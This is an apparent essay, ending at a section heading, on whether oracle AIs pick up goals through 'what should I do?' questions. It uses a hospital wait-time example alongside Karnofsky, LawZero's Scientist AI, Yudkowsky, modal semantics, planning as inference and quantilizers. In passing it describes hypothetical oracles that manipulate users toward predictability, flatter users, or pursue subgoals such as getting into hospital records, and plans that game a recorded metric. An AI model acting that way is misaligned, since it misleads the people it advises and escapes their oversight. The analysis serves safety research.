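# Can the question "What should I do?" bring goal-seeking into an AI that only answers questions?

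## Question-answering systems, agents, and where goals can enter

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. People decide for themselves what to do with the answers. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer alternative to agents, which choose actions based on the outcomes they lead to. An agent may reach its goal in ways nobody wanted, and a very capable agent may be hard to stop. An oracle seems to avoid these problems because it has no goal to reach and takes no action beyond answering.

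People mostly ask questions because they have goals. Someone who asks "What should I do?" wants advice that serves some goal, and a good answer has to favour the actions that serve it. The answer then looks much like an agent's plan, even though the builders gave the system no goals of its own. Whether goal-seeking has entered the system, and how, depends on the definitions of "oracle", "agent" and "goal".

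### Oracles, predictors, tools and agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the common idea behind these proposals as confining an AI to informational work, such as classification or prediction, and leaving humans to approve and carry out every action. In one of its examples, a system learns from chemical structures labeled by whether each turned out to be a useful drug, then sorts new structures into useful and useless ones. Doctors run the trials and decide what to give their patients.

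A system of this kind is often a predictor, which takes some information and outputs the probability that a statement is true or that a text continues in a certain way. "This structure will make a useful drug" is a statement. Language models learn to predict continuations, meaning the next stretch of a text. The two are easy to confuse, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) carefully distinguishes them. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, that is evidence that someone wrote it, and much weaker evidence that it is true.

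The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to have a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and to reshape the world to maximise it. Karnofsky objected that hardly any software works like that. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program as a whole doesn't maximise any single quantity, and it has no reason to trick the driver.

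Karnofsky contrasted tools with agents using two short instruction sets. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, whereas the agent executes A. Programmers can write either version if they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible for most or all modern software. In his account, the tool also takes D as fixed, and if more data would help, it can report this and leave people to collect it.

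The two versions differ clearly in execution, but not in calculation. Both search possible actions for the one that does best on P, so a badly chosen P gives the same A in both. With the tool, a human decides whether to act on A. Karnofsky held that it is a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything, and that one need not expect its summaries to be deceptive. Stuart Armstrong soon disputed this, arguing in *Tools versus agents* that an AI without preferences can still produce plans that have them.

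Karnofsky also distinguished tool AI from oracle AI. The writers he was answering pictured an oracle as an agent confined to a box, with a utility function and a narrow channel for its replies. The definition at the start of this section is broader, since it includes any system whose only intended output is its answers, however it works inside. Tool AIs, boxed agents, and predictors whose probabilities people read on a screen are all oracles under this definition, so calling a system an oracle tells us very little about whether it has goals.

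### Agency as a matter of degree

*The Scientist AI* (2026), by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, breaks agency into three components and treats each as a matter of degree. LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An oracle has more ability to affect the world than that person, because somebody reads its output.

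Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Oracle designers want a great deal of it, because an ignorant oracle would be useless.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's outputs favour some outcomes over others, all else equal. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as the breaking of a symmetry. Winning and losing are simply two ways for a game of chess to end, and a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers one of them. They set beside it a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, which engineers have trained on log likelihood. Under that rule the classifier's score on each case is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Suppose that 30 per cent of the patients with a certain complaint turn out to need a hospital bed. A classifier that gives such patients a probability q of needing one will score, on average,

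0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q),

and this is highest when q is 0.3. The best the classifier can do is to report the frequency. Its objective follows from the observations alone, and so Fornasiere and colleagues do not count it as goal-directed.

Now let the engineers give the "needs a bed" class double weight. The average score becomes

0.6 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Nothing about the patients has changed, but the output has moved from 30 to 46 per cent. Someone chose that tilt and could as well have chosen the opposite one. Fornasiere and colleagues call it a preference. It is a very thin preference, to be sure. The classifier has no plan and would do nothing to bring more admissions about, and the engineers may have had a sound reason for the weighting, since a missed case can cost more than an empty bed. But the example does show how little goal-directedness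 requires in this sense. A system can have some of it without any planning. (How to measure it in a system much larger than this one is a harder problem.)

Language models fall somewhere in between. A language model that only predicts human text is not goal-directed on this account. But developers can easily make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions or human feedback, or by adding scaffolding, which is software that feeds the model prompts and acts on its output.

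The division is useful because a designer need not remove all three components. Even a brilliant system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system without goals has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction, however vast they are. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that eliminating any one component would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss of control. The 2026 paper claims only that removing one substantially reduces the risks. The weaker claim seems better, because if each component comes in degrees, a real design will usually reduce a component without eliminating it.

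The main current attempt to build a non-agentic question-answering system is LawZero's Scientist AI. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The design pairs an estimator, which outputs only probabilities, with a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments and whose available actions depend on the estimator's approval. LawZero intends to train the estimator on data that attributes each claim to its source, and to withhold every signal about the downstream effects of the estimator's answers. Fornasiere and colleagues call this second property consequence invariance.

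### A hospital manager asks for advice

Suppose a hospital manager wants to shorten the average wait in her emergency department, which is 95 minutes. She could hire nurses, open a second triage desk, where patients are first sorted by urgency, or start the clock later, for instance when a nurse first speaks to the patient instead of when the patient arrives. Starting the clock later would shorten the recorded wait, but patients would still wait as long as before.

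She has an oracle at her disposal, and she might put her question to it in any of these ways:

- "How long is the average wait?"
- "What happens to the wait if we open a second desk?"
- "What should I do?"
- "What would an expert manager do?"

The average wait in the hospital's records is 95 minutes, whatever she hopes to hear. The question about the second desk requires a forecast, but she has already chosen which action to ask about, so the oracle only has to estimate its effect. A colleague who thought the desk was a waste of money could use the same forecast to argue against her. Neither question requires the oracle to rank one course of action above another.

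"What should I do?" brings in a goal, because no record contains the answer until somebody has settled what counts as better. If all that counts is a lower recorded wait, starting the clock later is easy and works at once. With P in Karnofsky's two instruction sets defined as the reduction in the recorded wait, the tool AI may well list that change first, while an agent would make the change itself in the hospital's software. A manager using the tool at least has the chance to see what is wrong with the suggestion.

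"What would an expert manager do?" again looks like a factual question, this time about a person. A predictor could answer it without scoring the three options on any scale of its own. But expert managers have goals, so an accurate forecast of what they would do will read like a plan for reaching those goals.

### Where the goal could be

Suppose the oracle replies that she should start the clock later. This reply serves the goal of lowering the figure in the records. The goal-seeking behind it could be in any of four places.

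The goal could be in the query, meaning the question plus any assumptions she gave the system. If she typed "What should I do to get the recorded wait under an hour?", then the goal was hers and the system worked out how to meet it. If she had asked how to make the recorded wait longer, the same system would have given her the opposite advice. Similarly, a driver using Google Maps supplies the destination.

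Goal-seeking could also enter through the answer's effect on its reader. Because users act on what an oracle tells them, Bengio and colleagues allow that one may view even a question-answering system as an agent that acts on the world indirectly. For example, a published forecast of a three-hour wait may keep people at home and so shorten the queue. Such an effect amounts to goal-seeking only once it helps determine which answer the system gives, since thermometers and train timetables also change what people do. If the oracle recommended the late clock because this manager was more likely to accept it than the alternatives, her expected reaction would have helped select the advice.

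The goal could also be in the system itself, left over from training. Bengio and colleagues describe an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Making the world more predictable would be a good strategy for such a system, and in the hospital that might mean talking the manager out of any change that would make waiting times harder to forecast. Such a goal would not depend on her wording, so it could distort the answer to the plain question about the second desk as well as the answer to "What should I do?".

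According to an older argument, an intelligent answerer must have goals inside it. Karnofsky quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who wrote that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, for example in planning how to acquire knowledge. Gwern makes a related argument, with examples from machine learning, that systems that choose which data to learn from and how long to compute tend to outperform systems that cannot. Yudkowsky and Gwern may well be right, but it would take a further argument to show that a goal about how to use computing time leads to a goal about waiting times in a hospital.

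The last place a goal can enter is the larger system that acts on the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe how even their own non-agentic design could become an agent if a user repeatedly asks it what would achieve some goal, has other software carry out the replies, and feeds the results back in as new observations. At the hospital, a small program could ask the oracle "What should I do?" every morning, make the change it recommends, and read in the new figures the next day. The program and oracle together would select actions by their outcomes, which is the definition of an agent, even if the oracle is the same one the manager consults from her desk.

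A goal in one of these places does not imply a goal in another. The manager's question can express a goal even if the system answering it has none, and a system that acquired a preference in training can receive a neutral question. The morning program is part of an agent even if the oracle would pass any test of harmlessness when tested alone. The remedies therefore differ too. Rewording the question will not remove a preference that came from training, and even careful training will not stop somebody from connecting the answers to the hospital's computers.

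## What "should" leaves unsaid, and who fills it in

The manager's question "What should I do?" does not mention waiting times, money or patients. Suppose her oracle has already forecast what each of her three options would cost and what it would do to the average wait, now 95 minutes:

| Option | Recorded wait (minutes) | Actual wait (minutes) | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nurses | 70 | 70 | 2 |
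| Open a second triage desk | 80 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Start the clock later | 45 | 95 | 0 |

She should start the clock later if she wants the lowest recorded wait, hire nurses if she wants the lowest actual wait, and open the desk if she wants the most actual minutes saved for her money. The desk saves 30 actual minutes per million, against 12.5 for the nurses. (The later clock saves no actual minutes and costs nothing, so this measure doesn't apply to it.) Three managers with these different goals could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what to do.

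A manager who picks the clock and one who picks the nurses have different goals, because they care about different waits. A manager who picks the desk may have the same goal as the one who picks the nurses, a shorter actual wait, and differ only over how much money each minute saved is worth, which no forecast contains. The nurses save ten minutes more than the desk for an extra 1.5 million, so they are the better choice only for a manager who would pay more than 150,000 to cut the average wait by a minute. A manager who would pay less than about 33,000 a minute should buy neither.

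The question therefore needs a goal and a rule for turning forecasts into a decision. It also needs a set of options, and the table omits some, such as changing nothing, or both hiring nurses and opening the desk. Finally, it needs a body of information, because a forecast made with last winter's admissions data may differ from one made without it. Until somebody specifies all four, "What should I do?" has several answers and no way of choosing between them.

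### Goals in the grammar of "ought"

Immanuel Kant divided imperatives into hypothetical and categorical ones. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they have a particular goal, as in "If you want a shorter recorded wait, start the clock later." Anyone without that goal can ignore it. A categorical imperative applies whatever people want. "Don't mislead the public about how long patients wait" is presumably meant as one.

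The manager could be asking for either, since "What should I do?" fits both readings. Other English phrasing sometimes shows which kind a speaker has in mind. *Priority modality* (Kaufmann 2026), a survey of such expressions, reports the case of neighbours who don't want a fence but must build one under city rules. They can say "We need to put up a fence", whereas "We need a fence" suggests that they want it. An oracle can answer a question about the manager's own ends once it knows what they are. To tell her what she ought to do whatever her ends are, it would need a moral standard from somewhere.

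"Should" need not involve a goal. Condoravdi and van der Torre (2016), in *Kratzer framework and instrumental modality*, contrast "He should be in his office by now", which states an expectation, with "You should be in your office on time!", which makes a demand. Kratzer (2012), in *The Notional Category of Modality*, gives words like "should" a single meaning with gaps that the context fills. One gap is the modal base, which picks out the possible worlds (complete ways things might go) that fit the relevant facts. The other is the ordering source, a set of statements describing goals, rules, wishes or what normally happens. World v is at least as good as world w if every statement in the ordering source that is true in w is also true in v. "You should do A" is true if you do A in all the best worlds.

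Suppose the ordering source contains two statements, "the actual wait is at most 75 minutes" and "the change costs less than a million". Hiring nurses makes only the statement about the wait true, while the desk and the clock each make only the statement about cost true. None of the three ranks above another, so all count as best, and "You should hire nurses" is false, as are the matching sentences about the desk and the clock. When goals conflict, someone has to say how much each one counts as well as what the goals are.

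Conditionals of the form "If you want X, you should do Y" put the goal in the sentence. "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A-train" can be true even when the listener is going to Hoboken. The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou therefore added a designated goal to the meaning of such sentences. In their proposal, which Kaufmann sets out, "to achieve p, you have to do q" is true if you do q in every world that fits the facts and where p comes about. If "should" replaces "have to", you need only do q in the best of those worlds, as ranked by whatever other goals apply.

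Given the three options in the table, "To get the recorded wait under an hour, you have to start the clock later" is true even for a manager who would never do that. "To get the actual wait under 90 minutes, you have to hire nurses" is false, because opening the desk would also achieve that. If the manager also wants to save money, she should open the desk.

An oracle can give any of these answers without a goal about waiting times. Kaufmann calls a reply such as "Take the A-train" disinterested advice, and the person who gives it may not care whether anybody gets to Harlem.

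### Whose information counts

The body of information that "should" depends on is harder to settle than it looks, because the asker and the adviser rarely know the same things. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B while flood water rises. The rescuers don't know which shaft and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and drowns only the miner who is lowest down.

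It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems obvious that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution makes "ought" relative to a body of information. The words "if the miners are in A" add that fact to the information before the "ought" applies. If the miners are in A but the rescuers don't know it, the rescuers cannot conclude that they ought to block A. This means giving up modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", for sentences of this kind. Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) identifies the dependence on information and the failure of modus ponens as the main features that Kolodny and MacFarlane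 think any theory of words like "ought" must explain.

It is easy to make the same mistake with an oracle's advice. The manager might learn that she should hire nurses if flu comes early this year and open the desk if it doesn't. It wouldn't follow that she should do one of the two today, before anyone knows whether flu will come early. Hiring temporary staff for two months might be better than either, just as leaving both shafts open was.

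Suppose an adviser arrives who knows that the miners are in A. A rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, and he replies, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" meant what is best given the rescuer's information, his reply would be false. If he were using "ought" in a different sense, to mean what is best given all the facts, they would not be disagreeing, although they plainly seem to be.

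Kolodny and MacFarlane then change the case so that the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about the water. He can tell that if both shafts stay open, the first rush of water will collapse a clay wall, sealing off A and flooding B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will give way in time, half the water will go into each shaft, and nine miners will certainly live. "Block A" is good advice, but someone who knew everything would never give it, because one of the other two actions would save all ten.

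Like this adviser, an oracle normally knows more than the asker but not everything. It should answer from its own information, including whatever the asker has told it. That requires no preference about the outcome. Kolodny and MacFarlane go further and hold that the truth of an "ought" depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. On that view, a manager who knows of a coming strike that the oracle has no data about can rightly reject its advice as false. Whether or not that view is right, she can correct for the strike only if the oracle tells her what its advice is based on.

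Even then the rescuers need a rule for choosing. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. If the rescuers follow a rule of saving the most miners on average, they should block A once they are more than 90 per cent sure the miners are there. If they follow maximin, a rule that compares only the worst outcome of each action, they should leave both shafts open even at 99 per cent, since blocking A might still kill all ten.

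Some semantic theories have built maximin into the meaning of "ought". Kaufmann doubts this, because cautious and bold rescuers can agree about the facts, the available actions and the aim of saving lives, and still disagree about what they ought to do. If she is right, an oracle cannot learn which decision rule to use by understanding the word better.

### Four ways to handle a missing goal

When the manager types "What should I do?", the oracle can ask which wait she wants to shorten and how much she would spend. It needs no preferences about hospitals to ask this, since a printed form could include the same questions. But she has to know the answers, and few managers could say offhand what a minute less of waiting is worth.

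The oracle could instead infer her goal. Her goal is a matter of fact, and her earlier messages and the terms of her bonus are evidence about it. The oracle might estimate an 80 per cent chance that she cares about the actual wait and a 20 per cent chance that she cares about the recorded one, and tell her what to do in each case. Again it needs no preference of its own, although it would need a rule for uncertain goals if she insisted on a single recommendation. An accurate inference can still be unwelcome. If her bonus depends on the recorded wait, and that is what she cares about, the oracle will correctly suggest the clock. A designer might prefer it to work out what she would want after careful reflection, but then somebody has to define careful reflection, and the definition will probably bring in a standard that isn't hers.

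The AI could also predict what a particular adviser would tell her. That is a question of fact too, and the standard comes from whichever adviser someone chose.

The oracle could also apply a standard of its own. If it tells everyone to "hire nurses" because it ranks actual waits above budgets, it has a preference in the sense used for the weighted classifier. Its builders could have given it the opposite ranking without changing any of its forecasts. Of the four responses, only this one requires the system itself to prefer some results to others.

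Today's chatbots probably do some of this. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers train current models to please their users, which in effect trains them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs and leads to flattery and goals nobody intended. A chatbot trained this way might seem to have inferred the manager's goal when it had only recommended the option she already seemed to favour, to win her approval.

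### Does an answer to "should" require the hard part?

Yudkowsky's remark that an AI needs goals to decide how to think comes from a longer argument, which he published in 2008 as *Dreams of Friendliness*. He was answering people who hoped that an oracle would spare them the work of building a "Friendly" AI, his term for one that cares about what humans care about. The argument runs roughly as follows:

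1. Good answers to hard questions are a tiny fraction of everything a computer could output.
2. To hit such a small target, a system has to plan how to acquire knowledge, distil what it observes, pick answers out of all the possible responses, and improve its own code.
3. A system that does all this is a powerful optimiser with the goal of answering questions, and that goal produces subgoals, such as getting more information.
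4. A powerful optimiser that doesn't share human values is dangerous, even if it only "wants to answer questions".
5. An oracle that can correctly answer questions about what people should do must already contain an understanding of "should".
6. Giving a machine that understanding is the hard part of building a Friendly AI, so an oracle does not avoid it.

Yudkowsky thought people missed the third step because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything. On the last two steps, he asked why an oracle that knew which questions humans should ask would need humans to ask them: "Why not just unleash the should function?" His example was the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He called an oracle that could answer it "FAI-complete", meaning it would be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. Replies in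 the comments, apparently his own, allow for a Friendly oracle that has learned what "should" means, checks the distant effects of its answers and can refuse to give them. He was unsure how much safety would come from limiting such a system to answering questions.

One commenter rejected the third step. A toaster makes toast because it can't do anything else, and a search engine is a complex machine for searching rather than a general problem-solver restricted to searches. You can't tell from the outside which kind of machine is answering, because having a goal depends on what happens inside. A system without a goal has subtasks rather than subgoals.

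The commenter insisted that the difference between subtasks and subgoals is more than a choice of words, and the hospital example shows why. To forecast the effect of a second desk, the oracle may first have to estimate how many patients arrive at night. If the figures are missing, an oracle with only subtasks will give a vaguer forecast, while one with a subgoal of getting the figures might look for another way into the hospital's records.

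Another commenter, Shane, proposed a system with no part that could try to get information. It would combine its data into one huge probability distribution, which people would query for the probability of one event given another. He compared it to GZIP, a program that compresses files. Someone, again apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a system searching through all possible programs for good predictors might find one that predicts well because it contains a dangerous AI. Shane agreed that this could be a problem but had a simpler, less open-ended method in mind. When asked whether his machine could infer Newton's laws, he guessed that the plain version could not.

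The subtask reply is convincing for systems that use a fixed and limited method, but less so for a system that can discover new methods, since nobody has specified those methods in advance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a predictor can model agents, and forecast the effects of its own answers, without anyone having optimised it for those effects. If so, the second step does not lead directly to the third, because the predictor can be optimised for accuracy alone. The paper still has to address whether an optimiser with other aims could emerge inside the predictor during training.

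The fifth and sixth steps depend on who supplies the goal. Anyone can type Yudkowsky's question about code into a chatbot today, so his claim has to be about answering it correctly. A correct answer does require the system to know what is right. The manager who asks which of three options has the lowest actual wait needs much less from the system, since a spreadsheet could sort that column. But her stated goal doesn't cover everything she cares about, and turning patients away would also shorten the wait. *Dreams of Friendliness* warns in general terms that strongly optimising for only some human values need not produce a good outcome overall. With only three options, she would notice the problem herself, but the more of the choosing she leaves to the oracle, the more it needs to know about the things she cares about but didn't mention.

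### One forecast per option

An obvious remedy is to stop asking "should" questions. For each option, the manager instead asks what the recorded wait, the actual wait and the cost would be if she chose it. The oracle answers, and she chooses. This is close to what Shane proposed, and it fits Fornasiere and colleagues' aim for the Scientist AI, which is to separate understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds.

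The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) makes this division cleanly in software. A forward model, a program that predicts what will follow an action, simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps. The planner discards every candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and defers if none is left. Otherwise it picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted goal value. A programmer could change the goal, or have a person do the whole selection step, without changing the forward model.

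The forecasts have to predict what would happen if the manager opened a second desk, which may differ from what usually accompanies one. Suppose hospitals tend to open a second desk when their waits are already rising. In their records, second desks will then coincide with long waits, and a system that merely reports this pattern will forecast a longer wait, even if opening a second desk would shorten it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* handles the difference with a "do-wrapper", which predicts the next state with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the prediction from there. The method is exact in the paper's test environments, where an action affects other variables only through the system's ordinary dynamics, but this condition will seldom hold in a hospital.

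Somebody also has to choose the columns. Without the column for actual waits, the table would show the later clock as the cheapest option, with the lowest recorded wait and no drawbacks. The table also doesn't show how many patients give up and go home. The manager can ask for more columns, but only if she thinks of them.

These problems are manageable with three options, and the remedy works. It fails when someone must first find the options. Suppose the hospital is considering twenty separate changes, each of which it could make or not. That gives more than a million possible packages, and the manager would need about two years to read the forecasts at one a minute, day and night. She will want a shortlist, but "Which ten packages are worth considering?" is another "should" question, with the same four things missing.

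She could have the oracle sort the packages by a column she names, and the goal would then be hers. But if she names the recorded wait, she may well get ten packages that all start the clock later. If she asks for ten sensible packages, the oracle needs a standard of what is sensible, which her request doesn't supply. Her staff could draw up the list and have the oracle only forecast the results, but then the hospital would consider only ideas its staff already had, and she may have gone to the oracle because they had run out of ideas. To get new ones, she has to let the oracle search by some measure of success, and a search over many options tends to find ones that score well for reasons she would not approve of.

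## How asking for success turns prediction into planning

A predictor can produce the results of such a search if the user asks it to assume success. The manager might ask about a hospital like hers: "It made one change, and its recorded wait fell below an hour. Which change was it?" The question doesn't use the word "should", and it has a factual answer, which the predictor can work out from how often hospitals make each change and how often each change succeeds. Yet the answer will favour changes that lower the recorded wait, whether or not they help patients. Researchers call this way of getting plans "planning as inference".

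### From forecast to plan

Write a for an action and G for the statement that the goal has been reached. The predictor starts with p(a), the probability that a hospital takes action a, and p(G given a), the probability of success if it does. Conditioning on G, which means assuming that G is true and updating, gives

p(a given G) = p(a) × p(G given a) / p(G).

Here p(G) is the overall chance of success, the sum of p(a) × p(G given a) over all the actions. The formula is Bayes' rule, which a doctor also uses to infer a likely cause from a symptom. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) draws the problem as a network of variables with a node G for the goal. The planner fixes the starting situation and G, then infers the actions in between. If success comes in degrees, the planner gives G a higher probability when the total reward is higher.

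Suppose that 39 per cent of hospitals in this position hire nurses, 60 per cent open a second desk, and 1 per cent start the clock later. The recorded wait afterwards follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 70 minutes for nurses, 80 for the desk and 45 for the clock, and a standard deviation of 10 minutes in each case. The chance of a recorded wait below 60 is then 16 per cent with nurses, 2.3 per cent with the desk and 93 per cent with the later clock. Multiplying each chance by how common the action is gives 0.062, 0.014 and 0.009, which add up to a p(G) of about 0.085. Dividing by that total gives the second row of this table, and the same steps give the others:

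| Recorded wait assumed | p(G) | Nurses | Desk | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 1 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| Below 60 minutes | 0.085 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Below 50 minutes | 0.017 | 53% | 5% | 42% |
| Below 40 minutes | 0.0036 | 14% | 0.5% | 85% |

The harder the target, the more the answer favours the trick. This happens even if the predictor has no preference, because the goal is in the query and the predictor only has to be accurate. If the manager instead assumes a recorded wait above 90 minutes, the same forecasts make the desk 91 per cent likely and the clock almost impossible.

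A system that maximised p(G given a) would choose the clock for all three targets. The predictor moves towards the clock more gradually because few hospitals use that trick. If all three actions were equally common, it would already give the clock a probability of 84 per cent for the 60-minute target.

When a question assumes that a goal was reached, the steps needed to reach it become more probable too. Suppose a manager must get control of the recording software before she can delay the start of the clock, and that 1 per cent of the managers who don't delay it get control for unrelated reasons. About 2 per cent of all managers then have control of the software, compared with about 85 per cent of those whose recorded wait fell below 40 minutes. A predictor asked what those managers did first would be right to mention getting control of the software, and an agent with the same target would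 have reason to seek it.

Longer plans work the same way. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the calculation for a series of steps, starting with the last. For each situation the hospital might be in at that step, the predictor finds the chance that each action succeeds. It then moves back one step and averages those chances over the situations that each earlier action could lead to, and so on back to the present. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training agents by reward, value functions measure how much reward an agent can expect from a given position. The logarithms of the chances of success are "soft" versions of these functions. So a predictor that works out those chances has done much of an agent's planning, even if it was only asked for probabilities.

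### How far the answer can stray from ordinary behaviour

No action can succeed more often than always, so p(G given a) is at most 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives a bound:

p(a given G) ≤ p(a) / p(G).

Assuming success multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/p(G). For the 60-minute target, this limit is about 12, and the clock becomes 11 times as likely. For the 50-minute target, the limit is 60, and the clock becomes 42 times as likely. For the 40-minute target, the limit is 275, which does not constrain an action that started at 1 per cent, since its probability can rise at most 100-fold.

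A matching bound holds for harm. Let c(a), which is never negative, be the expected harm from carrying out a. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions shows that if the manager picks an action at random with the probabilities p(a given G), the expected harm is at most 1/p(G) times that of doing what hospitals ordinarily do. The bound holds for every such c, so nobody has to list the harms in advance.

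The same limit applies to whole classes of actions. If disastrous packages of changes together make up one in ten thousand of what hospitals do, then assuming a wait below 50 minutes can raise their share to at most 0.6 per cent. *Dreams of Friendliness* raises a concern about a system that has to hit a tiny target among all possible outputs. Here 1/p(G) quantifies that concern, because it grows as the target shrinks.

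Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with a very similar guarantee. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as what humans would do, by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few per cent. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor showed that picking from the top 10 per cent does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times as much. The limit is 1/q, where q is the fraction the quantilizer picks from, so q has the same role as p(G) in conditioning.

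However, the two methods give different answers. With q set to 0.085 to match the 60-minute target, and the hospital's options ranked by expected recorded wait, the quantilizer starts the clock later 12 per cent of the time, hires nurses 88 per cent of the time, and never opens a second desk. Conditioning opens one 16 per cent of the time, because some hospitals with a second desk did get below an hour. The average recorded wait is 67 minutes for the quantilizer and 69 for conditioning. This fits Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this sense, although the quantilizer does better here partly because it starts the clock later slightly more often.

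The person who builds a quantilizer chooses q, whereas the manager chooses a target and may not know how small p(G) is. Asking for "below 40" allows more than four times as much distortion as asking for "below 50", though the two requests sound similar. An oracle should probably report p(G) next to its answer.

Both guarantees depend on the base distribution being fairly safe. If a fifth of hospitals already started the clock later, assuming a wait below 60 would make the trick 75 per cent likely, and the bound would still hold. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition could hurt conditioning too. If the manager asks her question afresh each month and some harm needs a particular sequence of actions, the monthly limits multiply, so the combined limit rises from 12 after one month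 to nearly 140 after two and over 1,600 after three.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to explain the appeal of quantilizing. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a randomly chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The paper also asks how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. In the hospital example, "at most 12 times as harmful" is reassuring only if someone knows roughly how harmful ordinary management is.

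### Lucky hospitals

The 73 per cent for nurses in the table is the share of hospitals getting below an hour that had hired nurses. If the manager hires nurses, her own chance of getting below an hour is only 16 per cent. The hospitals that succeeded with nurses were also lucky. Their recorded waits averaged about 55 minutes, whereas hers will probably be nearer 70.

Assuming success changes the probabilities the predictor gives to luck as well as to actions, which can make even useless actions look good. Suppose three winters in ten are quiet, and waits fall below an hour in half of the quiet winters and in none of the others. Repainting the waiting room doesn't affect waits, but managers do it in a fifth of quiet winters, when they have time, and never in busy ones. Overall, 6 per cent of managers repaint, but 20 per cent of those whose waits fell below an hour do, so assuming success more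 than triples the predicted chance of repainting.

An intervention query, like the earlier forecast of what opening a second desk would do, avoids this. It asks what would happen if the manager repainted, with the weather as uncertain as before. If w stands for the circumstances, the calculation is

p(G given do(a)) = sum over w of p(w) × p(G given a and w).

The ordinary conditional probability would use p(w given a) in place of p(w). In the example, success is 50 per cent likely given that someone repainted. If the manager steps in and repaints, success is 15 per cent likely, the same as if she does nothing, and she needs this second probability to decide whether to repaint.

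An AI assistant can make a similar mistake about its own behaviour. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from what both of them have done so far. If the assistant treats its own inaction so far as evidence, it may conclude that the person wants something that needs no help. The paper avoids this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, which carry no information about what the person wants.

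Levine finds a related fault in the standard mathematics of planning as inference. If success comes in degrees, the usual method sets the probability of success for an outcome with reward r at e to the power r, then weights each action by the average of these probabilities over its possible outcomes. One very good outcome can then outweigh many bad ones. For example, a fourth option might be an untested contractor who cuts the wait to 20 minutes one time in five and otherwise raises it to 110. The average wait with the contractor would be 92 minutes, against 70 with nurses. But if the reward is minus the recorded wait in minutes divided by 10, the method gives the contractor 18 times the weight of the nurses.

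According to Levine, the method goes wrong because it in effect lets the planner influence chance as well as its own actions. His correction holds fixed the starting situation and the way the world responds to actions, so the inference can adjust only the choice of actions. In the example, this means averaging the rewards before taking the exponential, which gives the nurses about nine times the weight of the contractor. The drawback, which Levine acknowledges, is that the corrected calculation is no longer the plain conditional probability one gets by asking what happened given success.

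Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue in *What type of inference is planning?* that planning is a distinct type of inference. One common type finds the single most probable course of events, even if it depends on lucky breaks. Another picks a fixed list of actions in advance and averages over chance. Planning, as they define it, finds the best policy, a rule that can respond to events as they unfold. They prove that this requires a different calculation, and find that the common types work well only where chance plays a small part, which they confirm on artificial problems and tasks from the International Planning Competition.

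Treating planning as inference therefore requires some care. A predictor's answer about successful hospitals will favour useful actions, but when outcomes depend heavily on chance, it may also favour gambles and coincidences. To get a good plan, someone has to ask about the effects of interventions and then compare policies.

### Sequence models that take a target

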